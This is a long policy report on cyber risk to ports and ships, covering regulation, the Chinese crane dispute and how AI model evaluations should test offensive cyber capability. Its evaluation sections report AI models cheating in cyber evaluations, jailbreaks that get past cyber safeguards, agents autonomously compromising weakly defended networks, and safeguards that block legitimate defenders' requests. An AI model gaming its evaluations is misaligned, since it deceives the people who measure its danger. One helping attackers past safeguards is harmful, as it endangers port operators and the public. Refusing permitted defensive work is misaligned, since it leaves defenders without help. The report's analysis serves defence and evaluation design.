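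Corpus Christi, the Texas port that exports about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil a day, had no dedicated cybersecurity staff four years ago, according to the Financial Times interview that Constantin summarises. It now keeps a small security team on call, and no attempted intrusion has got through its defences, according to KTRH's *Texas' Biggest Oil Port Defends Itself Against Cyberattacks* (2026). The claim about intrusions covers only the attempts that the port noticed.

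The port's own publicity complicates the account that it started from nothing. The Port of Corpus Christi (2022) quoted an official who praised "our cyber team" in a September 2022 announcement of a state cybersecurity certificate. Perhaps the team consisted of IT staff with other duties, or the chief executive was thinking of a slightly earlier date. The accounts of the port's ISO certificates are probably consistent, although they seem to conflict. BIC Magazine's *Port of Corpus Christi becomes the second US port* refers to the 2013 edition of the standard, while Wolski credits the port as the first in the country to meet the 2022 edition.

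Corpus Christi also plans for failure, which Reid says many operators neglect. If its computers go down, staff will use radios, binoculars and paper. This is more realistic for an oil port than for a container terminal, which has thousands of boxes to track. The port's plan doesn't cover the private terminals that load the oil, which have their own pumps, valves and staff. There seem to be no published drill results, so outsiders can't tell how many ships a day the port could handle this way.

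Beaumont, a smaller port in the same state, was at an earlier stage of building its defences. It hired an outside firm to audit its network in 2019 and was bringing in a contractor to replace old equipment in 2021, according to *Staying One Step Ahead of Cyberattacks* (2021), an article by the American Association of Port Authorities. By then Los Angeles had been running its operations centre for seven years. Beaumont may have caught up since. Starting with an audit was sensible for a port without specialists, because it identified what to buy first.

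Wolski advises small ports to install updates consistently, replace systems before their support ends, and buy a decent tool for detecting intruders on individual computers. Reid recommends exercises in which staff talk through an attack, and using the Coast Guard's free help. These measures cost far less than an operations centre and should deter many criminals, though not a patient state attacker.

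### AI on the defenders' side

AI could help most where staff are scarcest, by watching a network at night. In 2025 the Coast Guard's teams ran seven missions against networks that AI security products were defending. One product, which its owner had set up to recognise normal activity on the network, detected and blocked the team's attack tools within 30 seconds. Products left on their default settings detected nothing, Sivesind reports. The published summaries don't give separate results for the seven missions, so they don't show how often such products work.

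Thirty seconds is very fast, even compared with the ARTEX attackers, some of whom gained high-level access in under three hours. But someone had to adjust the product to the network first, and operators with no staff to watch their alarms have no staff to do that either. A small port that buys the product and leaves it on the default settings may be worse off than before, because it will believe its network is being monitored. Small ports could avoid this by sharing a monitoring service whose staff set up the product for each of them.

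AI can also speed up rehearsals of attacks. Defenders rehearse attacks to see which ones their alarms miss, then repeat them after making changes to check that the changes worked. In 2025, Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used the model Claude to imitate attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

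If that saving holds elsewhere, a port that could afford one test a year might run one after every important change. But the comparison is the laboratory's estimate, and the three hours don't appear to include the time its researchers spent building tools for the model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude. The test used a simulated plant. A port couldn't safely let an agent attack working cranes, so it would need a realistic copy of its systems, which few ports are likely to have.

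Software makers can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and British officials said in November 2026 that companies were finding and fixing far more of them than before. This helps an operator only once it installs the fixes. The Coast Guard teams detected 273 known exploitable vulnerabilities in 2025, and such flaws usually have a published fix. Many operators evidently lack the time and staff to install the fixes already available.

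Finding flaws faster may raise the risk to ships for a while. Suppose a ship can install updates only every 30 days, in port, and flaws become public at random times in between. Each fix is delayed by 15 days on average. In 2018, attacks came an average of 63 days after a flaw was published, according to CIR Magazine, so the ship would typically have been updated in time. With a gap of two days, it would be exposed to each flaw for about 13 days on average. If AI doubled the number of flaws that researchers publish, the ship would have twice as many known, unpatched flaws on average.

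The ship still benefits in the long run, because each fix removes a flaw that an attacker might otherwise have found first. Operators that install updates within a day benefit almost immediately, but equipment its maker no longer supports doesn't benefit because nobody will write the fix.

Operators that can't update quickly can still limit how far an intruder gets. According to Sivesind, ransomware on passenger cruise ships in 2025 encrypted the programs that ran hotel operations, but steering and propulsion kept working because they were on separate networks. Marlink found that 82 per cent of its maritime alerts came from the crew's part of the network. If that part is properly separate from the engine and the bridge, most attacks will occur where they can do the least physical harm.

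The sector's own AI tools also need defending, as Herrebaut's warning about poorly secured start-ups suggests. IBM's figures on weak controls around AI systems cover all industries, and nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for ports or ships. In DNV's survey, respondents named AI among the most promising technologies for their businesses, and 61 per cent thought the industry should accept more cyber risk if that made innovation possible.

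## What do the rules require?

American and European rules now require most large ports to plan for cyberattacks, train their staff and report serious incidents. Ships come under different rules, the most detailed of which apply only to new vessels. Much of this law is recent, and the main American deadline, for cybersecurity plans, is 16 July 2027. In June 2026 the Coast Guard asked companies not to send in their full plans yet.

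### The Coast Guard's rule

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) sets the American requirements. The rule was published on 17 January 2025 and took effect on 16 July. It covers American-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore installations that already needed a security plan under a 2002 law. Most freight forwarders need no such plan, so the rule doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover foreign-flagged ships, such as the VL Prosperity.

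Each owner must name a cybersecurity officer whom the Coast Guard can reach at any hour. The officer may have other duties and may serve several ships or facilities, which makes the requirement more realistic for small firms. The officer oversees an assessment of the company's networks and a plan based on it. The plan covers logins, software updates, suppliers and the separation of office networks from machinery. Each year, the company must also hold two drills and one larger exercise, and audit the plan.

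Several required measures address the weak points at Nagoya, which were remote maintenance, backups and logs. American operators must monitor suppliers' remote connections, protect their backups and test them often, and store logs where only privileged users can reach them.

The rule's deadlines are staggered, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025), a notice about the timetable. Owners have had to report serious incidents since 16 July 2025. Everyone with access to IT or OT, including contractors, had to complete training by 12 January 2026 and must repeat it every year. New staff must complete it within five days of getting access. Owners have until 16 July 2027 to appoint the officer, complete the assessment and submit the plan.

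Owners don't have to commission a simulated attack until they renew the plan, and the Coast Guard's approval lasts five years. A terminal whose plan wins approval in mid-2027 could therefore wait until 2032, which is a long time given how often the Coast Guard's own testers break into the systems they test.

### What changed in 2026

The deadline for cybersecurity plans was still July 2027 for both ships and facilities as of September 2026, according to MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026). The Coast Guard had asked in January 2025 whether it should give ships another two to five years.

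The paperwork is less settled. On 4 June the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) published guidance on scoping assessments and requesting waivers. It asked companies not to submit their full plans "until further notice", but was still accepting waiver requests. Nat Kemberling, who runs the maritime security firm BroCoTec, told MarineLink that companies putting off the work could face a bottleneck before July and penalties of up to $43,527. His firm gains if worried owners hire help, but he is probably right that separating a ship's networks can take months.

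If the Coast Guard needs more time to review a plan, it can acknowledge receipt and let the company keep operating under the plan it submitted. For a company that submits on time, a slow review should therefore do less harm than starting work on the plan late, though the company may still have to wait for consultants.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Applicability of MTSA Cybersecurity Requirements to Inactive Vessels* (2026) confirms that the rule applies to a ship that is out of service but keeps a valid certificate. Myers (2026) reported in *Washington Waves* that the agency issued more cybersecurity guidance in October.

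Local Coast Guard commanders, called Captains of the Port, approve port facilities' plans, and a central office approves ships' plans. Several companies objected that local commanders lack the expertise and that military staff move on too quickly to build it. The Coast Guard replied that it would provide enough trained people. GAO's review, published soon afterwards, gives the objection some support.

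At the end of August 2026, the Coast Guard announced an Office of Maritime Cybersecurity Policy. *Coast Guard Establishes Office of Maritime Cybersecurity Policy* (Lennon, 2026) describes it as the central authority on cybersecurity for ports and ships. The office had been publishing under that name since January, when it released a checklist for inspectors verifying training. A single policy office should make local decisions more consistent, but it doesn't add inspectors.

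### Ships under any flag

The starting point for most of the world's merchant ships is a 2017 IMO resolution. Shipping companies must already run a safety management system, a documented set of procedures that the ship's flag state or its representative checks. The resolution affirms that this system should deal with cyber risk, and encourages governments to ensure that it does by each company's first yearly check after 1 January 2021. Because governments are only encouraged to do this, how strict the check is depends on the flag state.

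The IMO's accompanying guidelines are recommendations. In January 2024, the European Commission drafted a proposal to revise them, *Union submission to the International Maritime Organization's 108th Maritime Safety Committee* (2024). Two months later, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) suggested changes in *Proposed improvements to MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.2* (2024). A third revision received final approval in March 2025, and the IMO replaced it with a fourth on 28 May 2026.

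The current guidelines list minimum controls, including an accountable person, an inventory of the ship's digital systems, yearly training and separate networks for operational technology. They leave the time limits for reporting incidents to each flag state.

A port can put pressure on a foreign ship even if the ship's flag state is lax. In its July 2025 notice, the U.S. Coast Guard announced closer checks on foreign ships for signs of poor cybersecurity that affects safety management. In serious cases it may detain a ship or refuse it entry. A 2024 executive order also lets Captains of the Port inspect and search a ship when there is a specific cyber threat, and take control of the ship in American waters. *The VL Prosperity Breach*, an opinion piece by Liz Martin (2026), reports that investigators spent four days aboard the VL Prosperity.

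Classification societies, the private bodies that certify a ship's design and condition, have two stricter requirements for new ships, E26 and E27. E26 covers the ship as a whole, including how its networks are divided and how its crew would detect an attack and recover. E27 covers the individual systems and equipment that manufacturers supply. Both apply to ships that sail internationally and whose building contracts were signed on or after 1 July 2024. They cover passenger ships of any size and cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage. The society's surveyors check the ship during construction and again in service.

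These requirements will take decades to reach the whole fleet. If ships last 25 years, owners replace about 4 per cent of them each year. If the first ships built to E26 entered service in 2026, about three fifths of the fleet would still predate the requirement in 2036. Older ships can adopt the same measures voluntarily, but adding a network boundary to a working ship is harder than designing one into a new ship.

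### European ports

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers ports more broadly than the American rule. It applies to port authorities, companies that run equipment inside ports, vessel traffic services, and companies that carry passengers or freight by water. Most firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt. The directive covers a shipping company's offices but not the individual ships it operates, which fall under the IMO and class rules.

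Managers must approve their organisation's security measures and take training. National authorities can inspect the largest operators at any time, but they check medium-sized ones only when something suggests a breach of the rules. Fines for the largest operators can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 17 October 2024 and apply it from the next day. Many were late, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27. A shipping group with offices in several countries may therefore have come under the directive at different times.

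| Rule | Who must act | Main dates | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard rule | Owners of American-flagged ships and US port facilities that need security plans | Reporting from 16 July 2025; training by 12 January 2026; plans by 16 July 2027 | Coast Guard |
| IMO resolution | Shipping companies | First yearly check after 1 January 2021 | Flag states, with inspections by port states |
| E26 and E27 | Builders, equipment makers and owners of new ships | Building contracts from 1 July 2024 | Classification societies |
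| NIS2 | Medium and large ports, terminal operators and shipping companies in the EU | National laws from 18 October 2024 | National authorities |

### The dispute over Chinese cranes

US concern about cranes in the country's ports has led to separate orders. Most of the ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, were built by the Chinese state-owned manufacturer ZPMC. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that some Pentagon officials compared the cranes to a Trojan horse because their sensors could record where military cargo was going. Coast Guard officials later added that the cranes' design allows remote control and servicing, which could also let an enemy disrupt them.

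In September 2024, after an investigation, two committees of the House of Representatives reported that some ZPMC cranes contained cellular modems that were not in the ports' contracts, and that the company had pressed ports for remote access. A modem has ordinary uses, such as sending maintenance data to the manufacturer, but it is a risk if the port doesn't know about it, since nobody will monitor or update it.

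ZPMC responded to the allegations in March 2024 by saying that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach caused by a crane. The most useful independent evidence is the Coast Guard's examination of more than 90 cranes, which found only ordinary weaknesses. That counts against a hidden means of attack in every crane, but not against misuse of the remote access that the manufacturer openly sought.

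On 21 February 2024, before the committees had finished, President Biden signed the executive order that widened the Coast Guard's powers. The same day, the Coast Guard issued a security directive to owners of Chinese-made cranes, and it issued a second that November. The Coast Guard shares the detailed requirements with owners in confidence, so outsiders can't assess how demanding they are or how many ports have met them. Since 2023, the US Maritime Administration, which promotes American shipping, has also issued non-binding advisories warning the industry about Chinese-made cranes, cargo scanners and logistics software.

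The United States imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes in September 2024, exempting some cranes already on order. It announced a further 100 per cent tariff in October 2025, then suspended it the next month for one year as part of a trade truce with China.

A tariff may lead a port to buy its next crane from another manufacturer, but it doesn't secure the cranes already on the quay, and it takes money from the budget that would pay for securing them. The 2025 cybersecurity rule should help more with existing cranes. The Coast Guard told a commenter who raised the Chinese cranes that they were outside the rule's scope, since it sets the same minimum for everyone. But a port that follows the rule has to list its connected equipment, document any remote access and separate its operational technology (OT) from its office network, whoever built its cranes.

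### Cost and duplication

The U.S. Coast Guard estimates that its rule will cost about $1.2 billion in total, or $138.7 million a year. This is higher than its earlier estimate, mainly because of drills, exercises and simulated attacks. It expects one simulated attack to cost the owner of a port facility about $24,800, and most owners of a single ship between $12,600 and $27,000. Those sums are small for a container terminal but a burden for a firm with one tugboat.

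The agency justified the expense by citing the White House's economic advisers, who argued that companies tend to spend less on security than would be best for everyone because part of the harm from weak security falls on their customers and partners. The NotPetya attack supports this argument, because its victims' customers lost more than the victims did.

NotPetya may have cost Maersk and its customers roughly $1.5 billion, somewhat more than the rule's total estimated cost, so preventing one such attack would pay for the rule. But an American port rule would probably not have stopped NotPetya, which reached Maersk through a Ukrainian tax program, and the attack's losses fell worldwide. The cost is reasonable if the rule works, though there is no evidence yet about how well it works.

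Operators of barges, towing vessels and small passenger boats argued that they have few computers and should be exempt. The Coast Guard refused because an owner can't know how much is at risk before doing an assessment. After the assessment, the owner can ask for a waiver. Requiring the assessment first makes sense for firms that underestimate their exposure, but it means that a company with almost nothing to protect must still pay for one.

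American shipowners also complained that their foreign competitors are exempt from the rule. The Coast Guard answered that applying it to foreign ships while talks continue at the IMO would disrupt the established system of port inspections, and that it might revise the rule once the IMO has set more specific requirements.

The complaint about duplicate reporting is harder to dismiss. Some ports, such as Seattle's, also run airports, and one commenter feared having to report the same incident twice. The Coast Guard replied that an operator must meet every reporting requirement that applies to it, but may ask for an equivalent arrangement where rules overlap.

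The agencies also define a reportable incident differently. The Coast Guard requires a report of an incident still under investigation if it could reasonably lead to serious harm. The rule CISA proposed in 2024, under a 2022 law, would cover only incidents that have already caused such harm. Early in an attack, before anyone knows how serious it is, an operator could therefore have to report to the Coast Guard but not to CISA. The Coast Guard passes the reports it receives to CISA, so the public would lose little if the operator reported only to the Coast Guard.

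### Deadlines and the speed of attacks

NIS2 requires victims to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. At the three-hour pace that the FBI reported for some ARTEX intrusions, an agent attacking one target after another could get through eight in that time. The total could be higher before the first warning is due, because the victim may not notice the incident immediately and an agent can attack several targets at once.

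The 2023 stoppage at Nagoya shows how the European reporting deadlines compare with the timeline of an ordinary ransomware attack. If NIS2 had applied and the clock had started when staff noticed the failure at 06:30 on 4 July, the early warning would have been due almost 36 hours before the closure ended, soon enough to help other ports check their systems. The fuller notification would have been due at 06:30 on 7 July, about 12 hours after the last terminal reopened.

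The American rule requires owners to report serious incidents "without delay" but sets no number of hours. Operators may interpret that phrase differently until the Coast Guard enforces it. The vague wording lets regulators demand faster reports as attacks speed up, without having to rewrite the rule. But a small company with only one cybersecurity officer may reasonably be unsure whether to report a ransomware attack before or after calling an engineer.

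Updates protect the operator itself, while reports mainly protect the next victim. The Coast Guard originally proposed that owners deal with any unresolved vulnerability. The final rule requires them to fix known exploited vulnerabilities in critical systems without delay. Attackers have already used these flaws, so the duty starts only after somebody has become a victim. When attacks typically came two months after a flaw was published, a careful operator had time to act before the duty applied. Now that the gap is under two days, an operator may have to update before the law requires it in order to protect itself. NIS2 requires operators to handle vulnerabilities but, like the Coast Guard rule, sets no specific deadline for installing a fix.

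The duty also applies only to "critical" systems, meaning those whose compromise could lead to a major security incident, such as serious disruption of transport. The cybersecurity officer decides which systems meet that definition. A terminal operating system (TOS) at a large port should qualify, but a forgotten office computer may not, even if an intruder could use it to get to the TOS.

An operator that can't install an update in time may use another documented protection instead. For example, a ship in mid-ocean could disconnect the affected system from its satellite link until it reaches port. This provision best suits fast attacks because disconnecting takes minutes. It works only if the crew hears about the flaw and can use the required inventory to identify which equipment contains it.

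Approval procedures needn't delay an urgent response either. Owners normally submit changes to a cybersecurity plan to the Coast Guard at least 30 days before they take effect, but in an urgent situation they may act first and notify the agency by the quickest practical means. The American rule would therefore have allowed DP World's decision to cut its internet connection in 2023.

Staffing is a bigger gap, because the rule requires someone the Coast Guard can reach at night but doesn't require staff to watch the network. Operators must monitor the connections between IT and OT, but the rule sets no deadline for responding to an alarm. It also doesn't require automatic isolation of affected machines, which the FBI recommends.

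The rules deal with fast attackers reasonably well in the preventive measures they require, but less well in the response times they set. Locking an account after repeated failed logins, asking for a second proof of identity and separating networks all work without anyone having to react, and the NCSC's findings on AI-assisted attacks support this kind of ordinary good practice.

### Where AI appears

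The Coast Guard's requirements don't mention AI. During consultation, one commenter argued that minimum standards were too weak for ports and ships that use AI and other advanced software. The agency replied that such organisations should identify their own needs in the assessment and add to their plans accordingly, which leaves the most automated ports to set much of their own standard.

NIS2 mentions AI in its introductory paragraphs, as a technology governments should encourage for detecting and preventing attacks. The IMO's 2026 guidelines don't mention AI, but they refer readers to the International Association of Ports and Harbors' voluntary guidelines on emerging technologies, which cover it.

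The IMO's code for autonomous ships is the natural place for rules on protecting the software that steers a ship. The IMO planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 1 January 2032. For autonomous ships that enter service before the mandatory code takes effect, flag states and classification societies will largely decide how well a navigation system must resist false signals.

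None of the binding rules creates separate duties for attacks carried out with AI. They would be hard to apply, because a victim often can't tell whether an intruder used AI. The American rule does require the cybersecurity officer to know about current threat patterns, and key staff to keep up with changing ones. The FBI's November warning about ARTEX therefore gives the officer a reason to include AI agents in the company's next drill.

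## What should evaluations of AI models test for?

Evaluations should test what AI models can do to networks with the defences that ports and ships actually have, and how quickly staff could notice an attack and recover. The leading AI laboratories rate a model's danger by other standards, such as its success against well-protected software. A model rated below their highest level of cyber risk may still be able to take over a small terminal's office network.

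### Where the laboratories draw the line

Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI gives a model the top cyber rating, Critical, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws and write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". A hardened system is one whose owner has removed known weaknesses and added extra protection.

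On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led tests, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. In an earlier notice, OpenAI had said that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

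Anthropic uses two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives "meaningful technical assistance" with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself, develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, places that model in Tier 1 but describes it as getting closer to Tier 2. Anthropic had not yet seen it produce a new offensive method.

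These tiers come from a compliance framework that Anthropic published to meet a Californian law in force since January 2026. The threshold table in Anthropic's better-known voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. An attack on a port could count, but a three-day closure of one terminal might not be severe enough.

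OpenAI, Anthropic and Google define cyber risk levels so differently that their ratings can't be compared. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic published ratings that looked opposite, and outsiders can't tell from them which model is more dangerous to a port. None of the three definitions singles out weakly defended targets. OpenAI's conditions concern hardened systems, Anthropic's upper tier requires independence and new methods, and Google's threshold depends on the scale of harm.

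An agent may need none of this to stop a port, because most of the weaknesses that testers find in ports are ordinary. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model could attack small company networks from start to finish by itself if they had weak security, little monitoring and slow responses. Many small ports probably fit that description. Five months later, Anthropic still put a stronger model in its lower tier. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, also did very well on simulated network attacks but never beat AISI's hardened range.

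Lower ratings can still lead to safeguards. OpenAI has added them to its models since February, when it first treated one as High, and Anthropic blocks harmful cyber requests to the public version of its Tier 1 model. The thresholds help a laboratory decide how much protection a model needs. A model rated below Critical can still be dangerous to a port.

A threshold based on the intruder's labour would be easier for ports to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a tier in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for models that can carry out damaging attacks for no more than human experts would cost. METR defines this as succeeding half the time on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. It offers the document as an example and doesn't recommend the threshold.

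The newer Mythos Preview had probably crossed that threshold by May 2026. It took over AISI's undefended company network, a job of well over eight expert hours, in more than half of its attempts. A port could also measure its defences in hours of expert work, since each protective measure adds to the time an intruder needs.

### Seven abilities and who tests them

A test should start from the harm it is meant to help prevent. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends starting with the worst outcomes, using precedents such as NotPetya, and then setting out the skills, tools and resources that different attackers would need. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also says this analysis should shape a test's design. The table lists the abilities identified by working back from the incidents at ports, ships and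 suppliers.

| Ability | Why it matters for ports and ships | Does a public test measure it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | An intrusion into office systems can be enough to close a terminal | Partly. Liu and colleagues tested web applications, and Irregular tested real software | Entry through staff or suppliers, with somebody watching the network |
| Moving from IT to OT | It decides whether an intruder can reach cranes or engines | Partly. Booz Allen's agents reached a control network in its own laboratory | Success rates over many attempts, on networks separated as they are on a real ship or quay |
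| Coping with unfamiliar industrial equipment | Equipment differs from ship to ship and port to port | Yes. Zhou and colleagues tested four controllers | Marine equipment |
| Causing physical effects despite safety systems | People could be hurt, or a ship could run aground | Partly. Zhou and colleagues used simulated processes with interlocks in the controller | Separate safety systems, and operators who can take over |
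| Altering records unnoticed | Staff may act on a wrong cargo record for hours | Apparently not | Staff doing their usual checks, and a measure of how long the change lasts |
| Acting on many targets at once | Cargo has nowhere else to go if neighbouring ports close too | Apparently not | How cost and success change when one person runs many agents |
| Raising the skill of novices | More people could attack small operators | Yes. Aguirre and colleagues ran a trial with 2025 models | Current agents, more participants and industrial tasks |

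Existing tests often end when an agent takes control of a network or finds a hidden piece of text. They are therefore poorly suited to attacks that alter records, where the damage depends on how long people keep trusting the altered versions. Testers could have terminal staff work a normal shift with their usual checks, then record when someone noticed the change and how long it took to establish which records were right. The results would depend as much on the terminal's checks as on the model.

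Most of the laboratories' own tests do not directly test attacks on ports. The four capability tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card measure how well the model finds or exploits flaws in browsers, open-source programs and an operating system. In one, the model wrote full exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against an old version of the Firefox browser that ran without some of its usual protections. These results are relevant to ports, which also use such software, but none of the four tests includes an industrial controller or a person responding to an alarm.

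### Defended and undefended ranges

An undefended cyber range is cheap to build and useful for ruling out danger. If an agent can't take over an undefended network, it probably can't take over a defended one. Once agents succeed, the range becomes much less useful to defenders, because it doesn't show which defenses would have stopped the attack.

AISI began by adapting public hacking puzzles. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic, and represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began to build its own ranges with varied operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

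A maritime cyber range would need several levels of defence, because defences vary widely across the sector. Evaluators could set up the same simulated terminal in three versions: one with a security product on its default settings, one with the product adjusted to the network, and one that also has a person watching the alarms. The Coast Guard's trials of AI security products suggest that adjusting the product could make a large difference by itself. Having an AI agent attack each version would show an operator how much protection each step adds.

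Designers' estimates of difficulty are a weak substitute for such comparisons. Irregular sorts the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real software and hardware, by how hard it expects them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent of the same three groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, so the grades carry some information. But a task that looks hard to a person may not be hard for an agent, so a port shouldn't assume that its most unusual old equipment is its safest.

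Testers also have to check how an agent succeeded. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one test in the Mythos 5.1 card, a model judges whether the agent used the intended flaw, but the judge is the same model that took the test. An industrial range could use a stronger check, such as a sensor that the agent can't reach, to record whether a valve really moved.

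### How long the defenders have

A pass or fail mark doesn't show how much time a port's staff would have to respond, which is what the port most needs to know. Suppose an agent enters a terminal's network at 20:00, triggers its first alarm at 23:00 and would reach its goal at 11:00 the next day. Staff arrive at 08:00 and need two hours to isolate the affected machines, so they stop the agent an hour before it would reach its goal. An agent that works twice as fast would trigger the alarm at 21:30 and reach its goal at 03:30, four and a half hours before staff arrive.

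Both agents would succeed on an undefended range. But if someone on call can isolate the machines within two hours of an alarm, the port stops the slow agent with ten hours to spare and the fast one with four. A test that recorded when the first alarm occurred and when the agent reached its goal would let each port work out whether it needs a night shift. The figure "solved in 15 hours" isn't enough, because it doesn't show when defenders could first have noticed the attack.

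Evaluations should also measure recovery. Rebuilding at Nagoya took much longer than it would have with clean backups. After an agent takes over a simulated terminal, testers could ask a recovery team to restore it and measure the hours until it can correctly release a container. This would cost more than ending the run at the takeover, but the results would be in hours, like those of a real outage, so an operator could weigh them against the cost of better backups.

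### What a success costs

Laboratories often report a success rate, and some report the cost of a run. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost per success, which is closer to what a criminal cares about. For example, two imaginary models might cost $85 and $1.20 a run, which is close to the prices AISI measured. If the first succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the second 3 per cent, a success costs about $283 with the first and $40 with the second. The weaker model would therefore be the better value for an attacker on a network that nobody watches.

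The order changes if failures have consequences. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance *d* of alerting the defenders, who then shut the intruder out for good. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If half of all failures raise an effective alarm, the strong model gets in 46 per cent of the time and the weak one only 6 per cent. An evaluation that reports cost but not detection would therefore overstate the danger of cheap models to a well-monitored port. If it reported only detection rates, it would miss how many attempts an attacker can buy for a few hundred dollars against a port that ignores its alarms.

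Agents get further with more computing power, so a test with a small budget can make a model look safer than it is. Running every test with a large budget is expensive, however. AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable, which would suit a maritime test range with slow physical equipment. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because AI helps them, and only tests that allow repeated attempts can measure this persistence.

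### Agents alone and people with help

OpenAI's conditions for a Critical rating concern what a model can do on its own, while Google's threshold concerns how much a model adds to what people can do. Ports need both measurements because a patient state attacker and an unskilled extortionist pose different problems, but the costs of the two measurements differ greatly.

Human trials are slow and need many volunteers. RAND's trial was too small to settle whether the 18-point gain it found for novices was real. A trial would need roughly 120 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of that size from a starting rate near 50 per cent, and almost 400 in each to detect a 10-point gain. By the time RAND published the results, four months after the trial ended, newer models were much more capable.

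Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In shipping, understanding specialised equipment may be such a bottleneck. A maritime trial could test this by asking computer-literate people with no marine background to interpret how a system works, with and without AI, without going on to simulate an attack. It would take less time than a full simulated attack and reveal less to anyone who read the results.

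The same researchers want standard uplift tests and rules that require developers to report how much their models help attackers. A common test would help more than another one-off study because it would let people compare results for different models. For shipping, it would be sensible to run agents against cyber ranges whenever a major model comes out, and to run occasional human trials to check whether the agents' scores still indicate what people can do.

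### Safeguards as something to test

Testers can measure a model with its safeguards on or off, and Anthropic sells both versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

A model can perform very differently with and without its safeguards. When the safeguards on Fable 5.1 flag a cyber request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic says the safeguards flagged requests consistently in all of its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. The scores for Mythos 5.1 therefore indicate the danger if somebody steals the model, defeats the safeguards or misuses vetted access. They also give an early idea of what downloadable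 models may be able to do some months later.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That cut successful attempts to about a fifth of the earlier level, but somebody who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is rarely enough for an attack, though, and the company may restrict an account after repeated attempts. Evaluations should therefore also measure how often a determined user can complete a whole task with the company's account checks and monitoring switched on, which the refusal rate per request doesn't show.

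AI labs also lack a common way to rate how serious a failed safeguard is. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, can unlock anything from minor behaviour to a wide range of dangerous help, so Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating them. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a shared rating. For a port, the most useful rating would reflect how far a jailbreak gets an attacker through an intrusion.

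Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive software. Anthropic draws this line because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack source code. But a port or shipowner that wants to check its crane or engine software often lacks it too. It would have to ask the manufacturer to do the check or apply for vetted access, which could be hard for a firm with no cybersecurity staff. Tests should therefore count how often safeguards block port engineers' legitimate requests as well as attackers' requests.

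### Who could supply a realistic port or ship

AI laboratories have models and computing power but no cranes or engine rooms, while universities have some of the equipment. The University of Plymouth's Cyber-SHIP Lab is built around real bridge systems from ships, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design has a testbed of shipboard controls called MariOT. Neither appears to have published a test of an autonomous AI agent. Munster Technological University's exercise for naval personnel shows that a university can also recruit maritime professionals, who could act as the defenders that most AI tests lack.

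A maritime laboratory may not need a full copy of a ship or terminal. It could connect real controllers to a simulated crane or ballast system, as Zhou and colleagues did with tanks and heaters. It would need controllers from several makers, because agents did far better on some than on others. Ports that are replacing old equipment could donate it, and storing it would cost little compared with buying it new.

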